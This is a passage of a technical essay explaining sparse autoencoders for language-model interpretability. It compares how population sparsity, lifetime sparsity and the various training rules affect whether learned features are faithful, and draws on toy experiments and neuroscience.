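# Which kind of sparsity makes sparse autoencoders find faithful features

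## What a sparse autoencoder does and what makes a feature faithful

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to find out which concepts the larger model represents. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word) it processes. This list is called the activation, and each position in it is loosely called a neuron. The sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person could recognise, such as "country" or "French text".

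Sparse autoencoder designs define sparsity differently. Some penalise activity on each input, some cap the number of active units, and some set a target for how often each unit fires across the data. The choice matters because a sum of a few directions can reproduce an activation fairly well even when the directions are wrong. Comparing designs therefore requires some account of which directions are right.

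### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time sometimes works in image models, where some neurons respond to curves and little else. It mostly fails in language models because their neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed the explanation that a model may represent more concepts than it has neurons. In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can all be at right angles to each other, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Far more than d concepts can therefore fit if each has its own direction and the directions may overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up traces of the others.

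The simplest experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition" used a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so when only one feature is active, each of its two neighbours gives a false reading of about 0.31 of its strength. The other two features give negative readings, which a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes. If features rarely occur together, errors of this size add little to the network's total error.

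Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a counterexample in which two features lie at right angles in a plane, rotated 45° from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, even though two dimensions are enough to hold two features separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. So even without superposition, the thing to look for is a direction rather than a single neuron.

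The assumption underneath is the linear representation hypothesis. It treats an activation x as approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

> x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Each fᵢ is the direction of one feature, a concept that the model represents, and aᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current input, or zero if the feature is absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Nearly all the other aᵢ would be zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the expected proportions as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features in total.

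Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) gave early support to the assumption that activations are sparse sums of features. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, they found that sparse sums described the activations of small models such as GPT-2 and BERT significantly better than they described control data. This supports sparse sums in general but doesn't show that any particular list of features is correct. Some concepts also may not fit this form. Shi and colleagues discuss work from 2025 in which days and months lay on circles in two-dimensional planes, and editing those planes changed the model's answers. They add that the circles could still come from several correlated one-dimensional features, so the question remains open.

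### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder turns the activation x into a list z of m numbers, one for each latent (a hidden unit of the autoencoder). The decoder turns z back into an approximation of the activation, written x̂:

> z = σ(E(x − c) + b)
>
> x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is a vector of d numbers. The encoder matrix E has one row for each latent, a pattern that the encoder compares with the activation. The activation function σ is a ReLU in the simplest case, and a latent fires on an input when its entry in z is above zero. The vector b holds m offsets that help set how strong the match must be before a latent fires. The vector c is a baseline of d numbers, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Column Dⱼ of the decoder matrix D is the direction that latent j contributes, usually with length 1. The reconstruction is c + z₁D₁ + … + zₘDₘ, which has the same form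 as the sum of features above.

The columns of D make up the dictionary, and its width, m, is typically large. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for activations of 2,304 numbers from the small open model Gemma-2-2B.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise a loss, averaged over many activations:

> loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

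‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(z) measures the activity in z, and λ sets how heavily it counts. In the original design, S(z) is the sum of the latent activations, but other designs build a limit into σ and drop S(z).

Without S(z), or a limit in its place, minimizing reconstruction error would leave the dictionary almost entirely undetermined. For example, suppose an autoencoder has 2d ReLU latents whose decoder directions are the d neuron axes and their opposites. It can reconstruct every activation perfectly, because each coordinate has one latent for positive values and another for negative values. Perfect reconstruction is still possible if all the directions are rotated together by any angle. Infinitely many dictionaries therefore have zero error, including the one made up of the neuron axes and their opposites.

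Sparsity helps choose between dictionaries that reconstruct activations equally well. Suppose the only active feature lies on the diagonal between two neuron axes. The dictionary of neuron axes needs two latents to express it, while a dictionary that contains the diagonal needs one. If activations are sums of a few features, a dictionary of those features should need few latents on a typical input, and most rival dictionaries should need more. This expectation can fail. Shi and colleagues review theorems for and against it, including an analysis by Cui and colleagues (2025) in which the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions.

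### Scores for sparsity and reconstruction

L0 is the number of latents active on an input, usually reported as an average over inputs. A lower L0 means a sparser description.

Variance unexplained is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. It is 0 when the reconstruction is perfect and 1 when the reconstruction has the same error as always guessing the mean activation. Many papers instead report variance explained, which is 1 minus this value.

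Loss recovered looks at the model's output instead. Researchers run the language model with x̂ in place of x and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They then compare that damage with the damage from wiping out the activation altogether:

> loss recovered = (loss with ablation − loss with x̂) / (loss with ablation − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with x̂ is 3.2, and replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss to 13. Loss recovered is then 98%. If replacing the activation with its mean raises the loss only to 7, the same autoencoder scores 95% by that version of the measure. Published studies use both versions, and Shi and colleagues caution that scores from the two are not comparable.

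*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) classes scores of this kind as structural metrics, which measure whether the autoencoder does what it was trained to do. They don't measure whether it has found the model's own features.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

One meaning of faithfulness is direction match, where the latent's decoder direction coincides with the direction of a true feature. It is usually scored by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Korznikov and colleagues find the closest decoder direction to each true feature and use a cosine of 0.8 as the threshold for recovery. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosines. Both procedures need a list of the true features, which nobody has for a language model, so direction match can be tested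 only on synthetic data. Researchers choose the feature directions themselves, add them up in random sparse combinations, and train an autoencoder on the results. The generator in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and many of the features belong to hierarchies such as animal, dog, golden retriever.

A latent fires correctly if it fires when its concept is present and only then. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires, and the F1 score combines the two. Synthetic data also allows these scores to be computed exactly. On real text, people can label a concept and check the latent against the labels, but a human label may not correspond to a single feature. Chanin's example is "is the letter L", which a model might represent as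 two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. A latent that tracked one of them perfectly would look like a poor detector of the letter L.

The last meaning, preserved behaviour, applies to the whole decomposition as well as to single latents. The model should behave the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and changing a latent should have the effect that its supposed concept implies. Korznikov and colleagues use a test that copies the latent values carrying the country of "Tokyo" into the activation for "Paris". If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Shi and colleagues set a higher standard, which is that an explanation based on features should also predict the results of interventions that weren't used to build it.

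A latent can have one of these properties without the others. In the toy experiment of Shi and colleagues' *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a decoder direction could match a true feature while its latent never fired when that feature was present. Among 22 features matched above cosine 0.90, this happened for 2 in a well-trained dictionary and for up to 17 in a degraded one. In a milder case from *SynthSAEBench*, making feature strengths more variable improved direction match but lowered F1 for every design Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, because weak occurrences of a feature became hard to tell from interference.

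### What good reconstruction leaves open

A dictionary can reconstruct well from a few latents without having found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs, with matching width and L0, on data built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 43%.

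According to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, recovery takes on the order of k·ln(n/k) dimensions when k of n features are active. Here that is about 100 dimensions, multiplied by an unknown constant, so the task may be close to the limit of what is possible. But the fixed-number design recovered 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally common, so the directions were recoverable in at least that version of the task.

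A sceptic could also say that 71% is not good reconstruction. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports 200 training runs with nearly perfect reconstruction, none of which recovered the full dictionary. The typical learned direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.5–0.7 with its closest true feature. However, those autoencoders had about ten times too many active latents, so they don't show that good reconstruction can occur with unfaithful features when the sparsity is right.

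*Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, tests the true dictionary directly, on synthetic data with 50 features, of which 11 are active on average. With only 5 latents allowed per input (an L0 of 5), the true dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained dictionary of mixed-up directions had 2.73. Training on reconstruction would therefore move away from the true features. With 11 latents allowed, training found the true features exactly. Reconstruction was a good guide in this toy case once L0 was right, but the right L0 for a language model is unknown. Even at a sensible L0, the design that reconstructs best doesn't always have the best latents. In *SynthSAEBench*, where 34 features are active on average and L0 ranged from 15 to 45, the design with the best reconstruction did poorly on both direction match and firing, and the design with the best latents reconstructed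 poorly. All of these dictionaries had a quarter as many latents as there were features, which the authors consider the realistic case.

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose decoder directions had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of their random starting points. Variance explained dropped only from 0.85 to 0.79. They take this as a sign that one can infer little about the learned directions from reconstruction, and it is some evidence for that. But the constraint is fairly loose, because a direction with cosine 0.8 to its random start can still have cosine 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start. With completely frozen random directions, variance explained fell to 0.58.

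A direction's variance is also an imperfect guide to its effect on the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Beyond the first token, disrupting that direction barely changed the model's output. An autoencoder trained partly to preserve the output used two latents for the same cluster.

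### Dead latents, splitting and absorption

Three defects are common in sparse autoencoders. Suppose a model has a single "dog" feature. A dead latent never or almost never fires on any text. In feature splitting, the dictionary divides the "dog" feature into several narrower latents, such as separate ones for poodles, terriers and golden retrievers. In feature absorption, the dictionary has a general "dog" latent, but it does not fire on golden retrievers because the "golden retriever" latent carries the dog direction there. This can happen even when the "dog" latent has exactly the right direction and perfect precision.

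## Population sparsity, lifetime sparsity and what each predicts

Dead latents, splitting and absorption all concern which latents fire on which inputs. An activation table records this, with one row for each input (for a language model, one token in its context) and one column for each latent. A cell is active (nonzero) if that latent fires on that input. In a sparse autoencoder, nearly all cells are zero.

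Population sparsity means that few latents fire on each input. Lifetime sparsity means that each latent fires on few inputs. The terms come from neuroscience, where they describe how neurons respond to stimuli that an experimenter shows to an animal.

### The same total, arranged differently

Suppose the table has N rows, m columns and T active cells. Counting by rows, the average L0 is T/N. Counting by columns, a latent that fires on cⱼ inputs has a firing frequency of pⱼ = cⱼ/N. The column counts also add up to T, so

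> average L0 = T/N = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

The mean firing frequency of an autoencoder's latents is the average L0 divided by the number of latents. With 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 64, it is 64/16,384, or 0.39%, whatever the training method. Halving the average L0 at the same width also halves the mean frequency. The average measures of population sparsity and lifetime sparsity therefore differ only by a factor of the width.

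Population sparsity and lifetime sparsity depend on how activations are distributed across latents and inputs. An L0 of 64 could come from 16,384 latents that each fire on 0.39% of inputs, or from 64 latents that fire on every input and 16,320 that never fire. The second arrangement would be useless as a dictionary of features.

A small example has four inputs, four latents and four active cells:

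| | Diagonal | One latent always on | One crowded input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Input 2 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Input 4 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Active latents on each input | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Inputs on which each latent fires | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

All three tables have an average L0 of 1 and a mean firing frequency of 25%. The diagonal table is sparse in both senses. In the always-on table, each row has only one active latent, but it is the same latent every time, so it carries no information about which input is present, and the other three latents are dead. In the crowded table, every latent fires exactly once, but they all fire on the same input, so the other three inputs activate no latents.

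### How neuroscientists separated the two

Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, described both kinds of sparsity under slightly different names. They called a representation sparse if a given stimulus activates only a small fraction of the neurons, and a neuron finely tuned if only a small proportion of the stimuli activate it. They treated the two as equivalent if the stimuli as a whole activate neurons spread evenly over the network, a condition that the always-on table does not meet.

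*What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) defines a "sparse distributed" code as one in which all cells have the same probability of responding across a class of images, and that probability is low for any single image. Field contrasted this with a compact code, which represents images with as few cells as possible. For the current terms "population sparsity" and "lifetime sparsity", *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (Romero, Radeva and Gatta, 2014) cites a 2001 paper by Willmore and Tolhurst. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* (Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst, 2012) reports that population sparseness is surprisingly poorly correlated with lifetime sparseness for some coding schemes.

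Counting active cells is harder for neurons than for latents, because neurons have graded firing rates and rarely fall completely silent. The usual solution is the Treves–Rolls measure. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, define it for one neuron and n stimuli as

> a = (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)

where rᵢ is the firing rate in response to stimulus i. This is the square of the mean rate divided by the mean of the squared rates. For a neuron that either fires at one fixed rate or doesn't fire, a is simply the share of stimuli that make it fire, so a low value means a sparse response. In 2000 Vinje and Gallant, in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, rescaled the measure so that a high value means sparse:

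> S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

S is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every stimulus and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

Willmore and Tolhurst's group applied the same formula to rows (all neurons' responses to one image) to get population sparseness, and to columns (one neuron's responses to all images) to get lifetime sparseness. In the always-on table, each row has S = 1 and the one active column has S = 0. The three dead columns have no score because the formula divides zero by zero. Averaging lifetime sparseness over latents therefore leaves out the dead ones, so researchers have to count them separately.

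Spontaneous firing raises a in biological neurons. Rolls and Tovee found a mean a of 0.65 over 68 images, for neurons in the macaque temporal cortex that respond mainly to faces. When they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate, the mean fell to 0.33. Latents need no such correction, since an inactive latent is exactly zero.

Vinje and Gallant recorded 61 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of two macaques. They varied how much of a natural scene the animal saw, from just the region that drives the neuron directly to an area four times that diameter. Mean lifetime sparseness rose from 41% to 62%. To check population sparseness as well, they pooled the responses of all cells to all stimuli and computed the kurtosis, which is high when most responses are small and a few are very large. Kurtosis rose from 4.1 to 10.2. However, pooling discards which row and column each response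 came from. The three small tables each contain four ones and twelve zeros, so any pooled statistic is the same for all three.

Measuring both kinds of sparsity directly requires many neurons and many stimuli. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes...* (2018), Tang, Zhang and colleagues imaged 1,225 neurons in one macaque and 982 in another while showing them 2,250 natural images. They counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of that neuron's peak response. On average, a single image strongly activated 0.49% of the neurons in the first animal and 0.42% in the second. A single neuron responded strongly to 0.49% of the images in the first animal and 0.41% in the second.

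The two percentages have to match, apart from rounding, because both count the same entries in the same table of neurons and images. In the first animal, 6.0 neurons per image times 2,250 images gives 13,500 strong responses, and 11 images per neuron times 1,225 neurons gives 13,475. Tang and colleagues took the close match as a sign that the two kinds of sparseness go together, but it follows from the arithmetic. The low level of activity is still a real finding. The half-of-peak criterion also can't reveal a dead neuron, since every neuron passes it on its own best image.

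Recordings from the auditory cortex of awake rats show how uneven the columns can be. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador, 2008) reports that a sound typically drove fewer than 5% of neurons to a high firing rate at any instant. But about 16% of the 145 neurons produced half of the spontaneous spikes, and half of the neurons tested didn't change their firing for any sound. Those unresponsive neurons might have responded to other sounds, just as a latent that looks dead on one sample of text might fire on another.

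The always-on table also has a biological counterpart. In *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021) simulated 100 neurons in two ways. In one simulation each stimulus activated a different random set of neurons, and in the other every stimulus activated the same set. A standard measure of population sparseness was 1.705 for both. They proposed a further index, the average correlation between the population's responses to different stimuli, which is 0 for the random sets and 1 for the repeated set. In recordings from several areas of macaque cortex, this index ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. In their model, much of this correlation comes from differences in spontaneous activity between neurons, so the high values don't show that the same few neurons produce all the stimulus-driven responses. Still, a good population sparseness score is weak evidence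 that different stimuli activate different neurons.

### Why sparse rows and even columns give lifetime sparsity

*Sparse Filtering* (Ngiam, Koh and colleagues, 2011) turned these ideas into a learning algorithm. It lists three desirable properties of a table of activations: population sparsity, lifetime sparsity and high dispersal. High dispersal means that activity is spread evenly over the units, and the test for it is whether every unit has about the same mean squared activation over the data. Principal component analysis fails this test because its leading components are active on almost every example.

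They argued that population sparsity and high dispersal together imply lifetime sparsity. A table with sparse rows contains many zeros. If activity is spread evenly over the columns, so are the zeros, and every column must contain many of them. If k latents are active on each of N inputs, the table has kN active cells. Dividing these evenly among m columns gives kN/m active cells per column, or a firing frequency of k/m. The always-on table has sparse rows but lacks high dispersal.

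Sparse filtering enforces both properties with two normalisations and one sum. It first divides each unit's activations by their length (the square root of the sum of squares) over all examples, which makes the units equally active. It then divides each example's activations by their length over all units. Finally, it adds up the absolute values of the results and adjusts the weights to minimise the total. Because each example's activations now have length 1, their sum is smallest when only one unit is active. With four units, the sum is 1 in that case and 2 when all four are equally active. Each example's sum equals √(ma), a rescaled Treves–Rolls measure.

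The three small tables show the effect of the first normalisation. Ngiam and colleagues used a smoothed absolute value as their activation function, so an inactive unit has a value of 0.0001 instead of exactly zero. In the always-on table, dividing each column by its length turns the active column into four values of 0.5. The three dead columns also become 0.5s, because the tiny values in each are equal. Every row then has four equal entries, and the total is 8, the worst possible. The crowded table also comes to 8, because its three empty rows become rows of equal entries. The diagonal comes to about 4, the best possible. The objective has no explicit term for lifetime sparsity, but it gives the best score to the only table that is sparse by both rows and columns.

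The argument is loose, though, because units with equal mean squares can fire on different numbers of examples. A unit that fires on every example with strength 1 has the same mean square as one that fires on 1% of examples with strength 10. Romero and colleagues made this objection and proposed a stricter condition called strong lifetime sparsity, which requires every output to be either fully on or fully off, and to be on for the same number of inputs as every other output, so there can be no dead outputs. They also required exactly one active output per input. With as many outputs as inputs, only the diagonal table and its rearrangements satisfy both conditions.

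High dispersal also doesn't guarantee a good code. Willmore and colleagues trained 256 model neurons on natural images, with each neuron learning independently of the others. Many ended up with nearly the same preferred pattern, and together they spanned only 99 of a possible 256 independent directions. Neurons that suppressed one another spanned up to 175, yet dispersal was higher in the redundant network without suppression. A sparse autoencoder could likewise have evenly used latents simply because several are copies of one another.

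### What each training method controls

Ngiam and colleagues used "sparse autoencoder" to mean a network with a target for each unit's average activity, which they classed as a way to optimise lifetime sparsity. Most methods used on language models today control something other than each unit's average activity.

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) classifies sparsity rules by where they limit the number of active features. It treats a batch as a table with a row for each input and a column for each feature, in which the autoencoder may keep only a limited number of active cells. All the rules in this scheme keep the largest values, on the assumption that these contribute most to the reconstruction. TopK keeps the k largest values in each row. Ayonrinde introduces two other rules: Feature Choice, which keeps a set number in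 each column, and Mutual Choice, which keeps the largest values anywhere in the table. BatchTopK is closely related to Mutual Choice.

Penalties discourage activity without setting a limit on it. The L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of all latent activations to the loss. An L0 penalty adds the same amount for every active cell, however strong its activation. JumpReLU autoencoders use an L0 penalty. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes how their developers trained a threshold for each latent while penalizing the mean number of active latents per token.

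The L1 penalty, usually described as a penalty on each input, is equally a penalty on each latent's average activity, because the sum over the whole table is the same whether one adds it up by rows or by columns. All three small tables have the same L1 penalty and the same L0 penalty, and a penalty on the total can't by itself favour one arrangement over another.

| Method | What it controls in the activation table | What it leaves open |
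|---|---|---|
| TopK | The count in each row | The count in each column |
| BatchTopK and Mutual Choice | The total count in a batch | The counts in rows and columns |
| L1 penalty | The price of each unit of activity | The total, and its arrangement |
| L0 penalty | The price of each active cell | The total, and its arrangement |
| Frequency targets and Feature Choice | The count in each column | The count in each row |

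A table of four inputs and four latents has 1,820 possible placements of four active cells, and a limit on the total allows all of them. A limit of one active cell per row allows 256, including the always-on table. A limit of one per column also allows 256, including the crowded table. The row and column limits together allow 24, which are the diagonal and its rearrangements.

Classifying methods by what they control groups L1 with L0 and separates both from TopK. A second test groups them differently, by whether the best latents for one input depend on the other inputs when the dictionary is fixed.

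Under an L1 penalty they don't. The total loss is a sum with one term for each input, and each term contains only that input's error and that input's activations:

> ‖xᵢ − c − Dzᵢ‖² + λ(zᵢ₁ + … + zᵢₘ)

Here zᵢ is row i of the table, D is the decoder matrix and c is the baseline. Minimising the total means minimising each row's term separately. This is also true with an L0 penalty, and with TopK, where the task is to find the best k latents for each input. So although the L1 penalty is summed over the whole table, the trade-off between error and activity is made separately for each row.

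A column rule couples the inputs, because whether latent 7 may fire on input 12 depends on how many other inputs already use latent 7. Romero and colleagues' algorithm, for example, builds a target table for the network to imitate. It goes through the inputs one by one and selects the output with the strongest response after subtracting a penalty, which grows each time that output is selected. An input near the end of the data can therefore get a different output from an identical input near the beginning.

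BatchTopK also couples inputs, but only through a single cutoff for the whole batch. Once the cutoff is known, each input can be treated separately, and the rule doesn't favour latents that have fired too little over those that have fired a lot. Below, "row rules" are methods that treat inputs separately, and "column rules" are methods that set a frequency for each latent. BatchTopK behaves like a row rule for most purposes. These distinctions apply only to how latents are chosen for a given dictionary. During training, inputs always affect one another indirectly because they share the same encoder and decoder.

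### Four predictions

These distinctions suggest which defects each kind of method should produce. The predictions come partly from published arguments and partly from counting cells in the table.

**Prediction 1: Row rules allow both dead and dense latents, and a floor on firing frequency prevents dead ones.**

This prediction is already in the literature. Ayonrinde points out that TopK can leave some latents inactive for a whole batch, whereas Feature Choice makes every latent fire in every batch. Romero and colleagues make the same argument for strong lifetime sparsity, and Ngiam and colleagues recommend dispersal partly because it stops the same units from always being active.

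*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses a common definition of a dense latent as one that fires on more than 10% of inputs. If an SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, then 640 latents firing on 10% of inputs each would use up the budget. The other 15,744 would be dead, and the SAE would still satisfy a row rule.

Allowing an outcome does not guarantee it, but Ayonrinde expects dead latents because of a feedback loop. A latent that rarely fires receives fewer updates in training, so it becomes less useful and fires even less. A minimum firing frequency breaks this loop, but ruling out dense latents also requires a maximum.

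A floor on how often a latent fires doesn't guarantee that its firings are correct. Ayonrinde used batches of 1,536 inputs, so a latent that fires in every batch fires on at least 0.065% of inputs. If the feature it represents is rarer than that, some of its firings must be false. This last point is an inference from the counts.

**Prediction 2: Row rules are indifferent to pure splitting, and a frequency ceiling below a feature's true rate forces it.**

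This prediction is an inference. Suppose "dog" is present on 2% of inputs. One latent could fire on all of them, or four latents with the same decoder direction could share them, each firing on 0.5% of inputs and never two at once. Each row has the same number of active cells either way. The reconstruction and the L1 penalty are also the same, so a row rule has no means of preferring the single latent. (Real breeds of dog differ, so narrower latents may also reconstruct them better. That is a separate pressure towards splitting.)

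If dogs appear in 2% of inputs and each latent can fire on at most 0.5%, a single dog latent can cover at most a quarter of the dog inputs. On the rest, either the reconstruction loses the dog direction or other latents supply it. Training minimises reconstruction error, so other latents will probably supply it, and the dictionary splits the feature. The split needn't follow breeds or any other distinction that the model makes, as long as each group of inputs is small enough to stay under the 0.5% limit.

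**Prediction 3: Row rules reward absorption, and a frequency target resists it only if the target is near the feature's true rate.**

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that previous studies traced absorption to hierarchies of features, in which the specific feature appears only when the general one does. For example, every golden retriever is a dog, so an accurate dictionary needs two latents to represent a golden retriever, one for "dog" and one for "golden retriever". But if the "golden retriever" latent's direction also contains the dog direction, that latent is enough on its own. With a sparsity penalty, using one latent instead of two reduces the penalty. TopK has no such penalty, but it limits the number of active latents, so using one fewer here means another can activate to reduce the error.

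The second half is an inference. Suppose again that dogs appear on 2% of inputs, and golden retrievers on 0.5%. Absorption lowers the dog latent's firing frequency from 2% to 1.5%. A target of 2% would penalize this drop, but absorption is one way to meet a target of 1.5% exactly, and a lower target would favour even more absorption. Using a frequency target to prevent absorption therefore requires knowing roughly how common the feature is, which is rarely possible before training. Even with the right target, the dog latent could fail to fire on golden retrievers and still reach 2% by firing on wolves, because the target only constrains how often the latent fires.

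**Prediction 4: One uniform frequency target distorts features whose true rates differ.**

Ayonrinde found that the firing frequencies of published TopK autoencoders closely followed a Zipf distribution, in which a few latents fire very often and most fire rarely (R² = 0.982). Ayonrinde therefore chose Zipf-shaped targets rather than uniform ones, even though a firing carries the most information when all latents are equally common and equally informative.

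Neuroscience gives a similar reason to expect unequal rates. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) explain that if neurons are feature detectors, their lifetime sparsity depends on how common their preferred features are. A neuron tuned to coarse patterns, which are common in natural scenes, fires often, while a neuron tuned to one face fires rarely. Using computer models of 443 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4, a later visual area, they found a continuum from very sparse to non-sparse responses. Feature frequency is only part of the explanation, since neurons with more baseline activity were also less sparse.

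We can bound the distortion using the share p of inputs that contain a feature and the share q on which its latent fires. The feature and the latent's firing can coincide on at most the smaller share, so the latent's recall is at most q/p and its precision is at most p/q.

In the SynthSAEBench generator, the 16,384 features have base firing rates from 0.05% to 40%, and 34 are active on average. With one latent per feature, a uniform firing-rate target would have to be 34/16,384, or 0.21%, to match that average. A latent for the most common feature could have a recall of at most about 0.5%, and covering all of that feature's occurrences would take about 193 latents. A latent for the rarest feature could have a precision of at most 24%. A uniform target should therefore split common features across latents and cause false firings in the latents for rare features.

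The evidence about real models is the weak point. Ayonrinde's Zipf curve describes latents from a method that places no limit on how unevenly they fire. If those dictionaries split or absorbed features, the latents fire at different frequencies from the features, and the true distribution could be more or less uneven than the curve.

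## L1 penalties on the activations of each input

The L1 penalty was the first row rule applied to language models. It comes from sparse coding, a theory of vision in which the brain describes each image with a few active cells out of a large set. In the 1990s Olshausen and Field used sparse codes of natural images to explain the behaviour of simple cells, neurons in V1 that respond to edges at particular positions and angles. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* cites their work as the precursor of sparse autoencoders.

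Sparse coding has no encoder, so for each new image an algorithm must search step by step for the combination of dictionary directions that best balances error against activity. A sparse autoencoder learns an encoder that produces a combination in one pass. This is faster, and limiting the encoder to one pass may also be useful. Bricken and colleagues argued in 2023 that a stronger search could find features that the language model itself cannot access. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) leave that question open in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

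In 2023, Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. separately trained L1 autoencoders on language models. Many of the latents were readable, but the reconstructions lost a lot of information. When Cunningham et al. replaced one layer's activations in the small model Pythia-70m with reconstructions, the model's perplexity (a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token) rose from 25 to 40. In *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) started from this gap and traced part of it to the L1 penalty.

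### A stand-in for counting

Researchers want few active latents, but they penalize the sum of the latents' activations because the number of active latents is hard to minimize directly. Finding the smallest set of latents that reconstructs an activation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The count also has a gradient of zero wherever the gradient is defined, so gradient descent can't reduce it. If a latent's activation falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the count stays the same, while the L1 penalty falls by 0.01λ.

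The sum is a reasonable substitute because it grows when a feature is spread over several directions. For the feature on the diagonal between two neuron axes, at a strength of 1, a diagonal latent needs an activation of 1, while two latents on the axes need about 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. (A penalty on squared activations would be 1 in both cases.) In general, if all decoder directions have length 1, the activations that produce a given vector sum to at least the vector's length, and they reach that minimum only when every active latent points exactly along the vector. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use this bias toward aligned directions to explain why the most important latents of L1 autoencoders reappear reliably when training starts from another random seed.

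Dictionaries with nearly the same squared error and L1 total can still differ in how many latents they activate per input (L0). Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 describes cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 total by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

Choosing λ also does not fix L0 in advance. In the same updates, autoencoders with 131,072 latents and λ = 5 had an average L0 of 39 on the MLP (the feed-forward part of a layer) of a one-layer model and 70 on an MLP in a four-layer model. Raising λ to 10 lowered these averages to 20 and 26. Getting a particular L0 therefore requires training at several values of λ and measuring the L0 each one produces.

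The penalty also has a loophole. Divide every latent activation by 1,000 and multiply every decoder direction by 1,000. The reconstruction and the number of active latents stay exactly the same, but the penalty falls to a thousandth of its value. Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by holding every decoder direction at length 1. In the April 2024 updates, Anthropic's team instead let the lengths vary and put them into the penalty:

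> λ(z₁‖D₁‖ + z₂‖D₂‖ + … + zₘ‖Dₘ‖)

Now the growth of D cancels any shrinking of z. The team believed this was its most important change since 2023.

### Shrinkage

Suppose a feature has strength a on some input, one latent has exactly the right direction with length 1, and no other latent overlaps with it. If the latent reports a strength of z, the loss from this feature is

> (a − z)² + λz

The slope with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. A latent can't have a negative activation, so the best value is

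> z = max(a − λ/2, 0)

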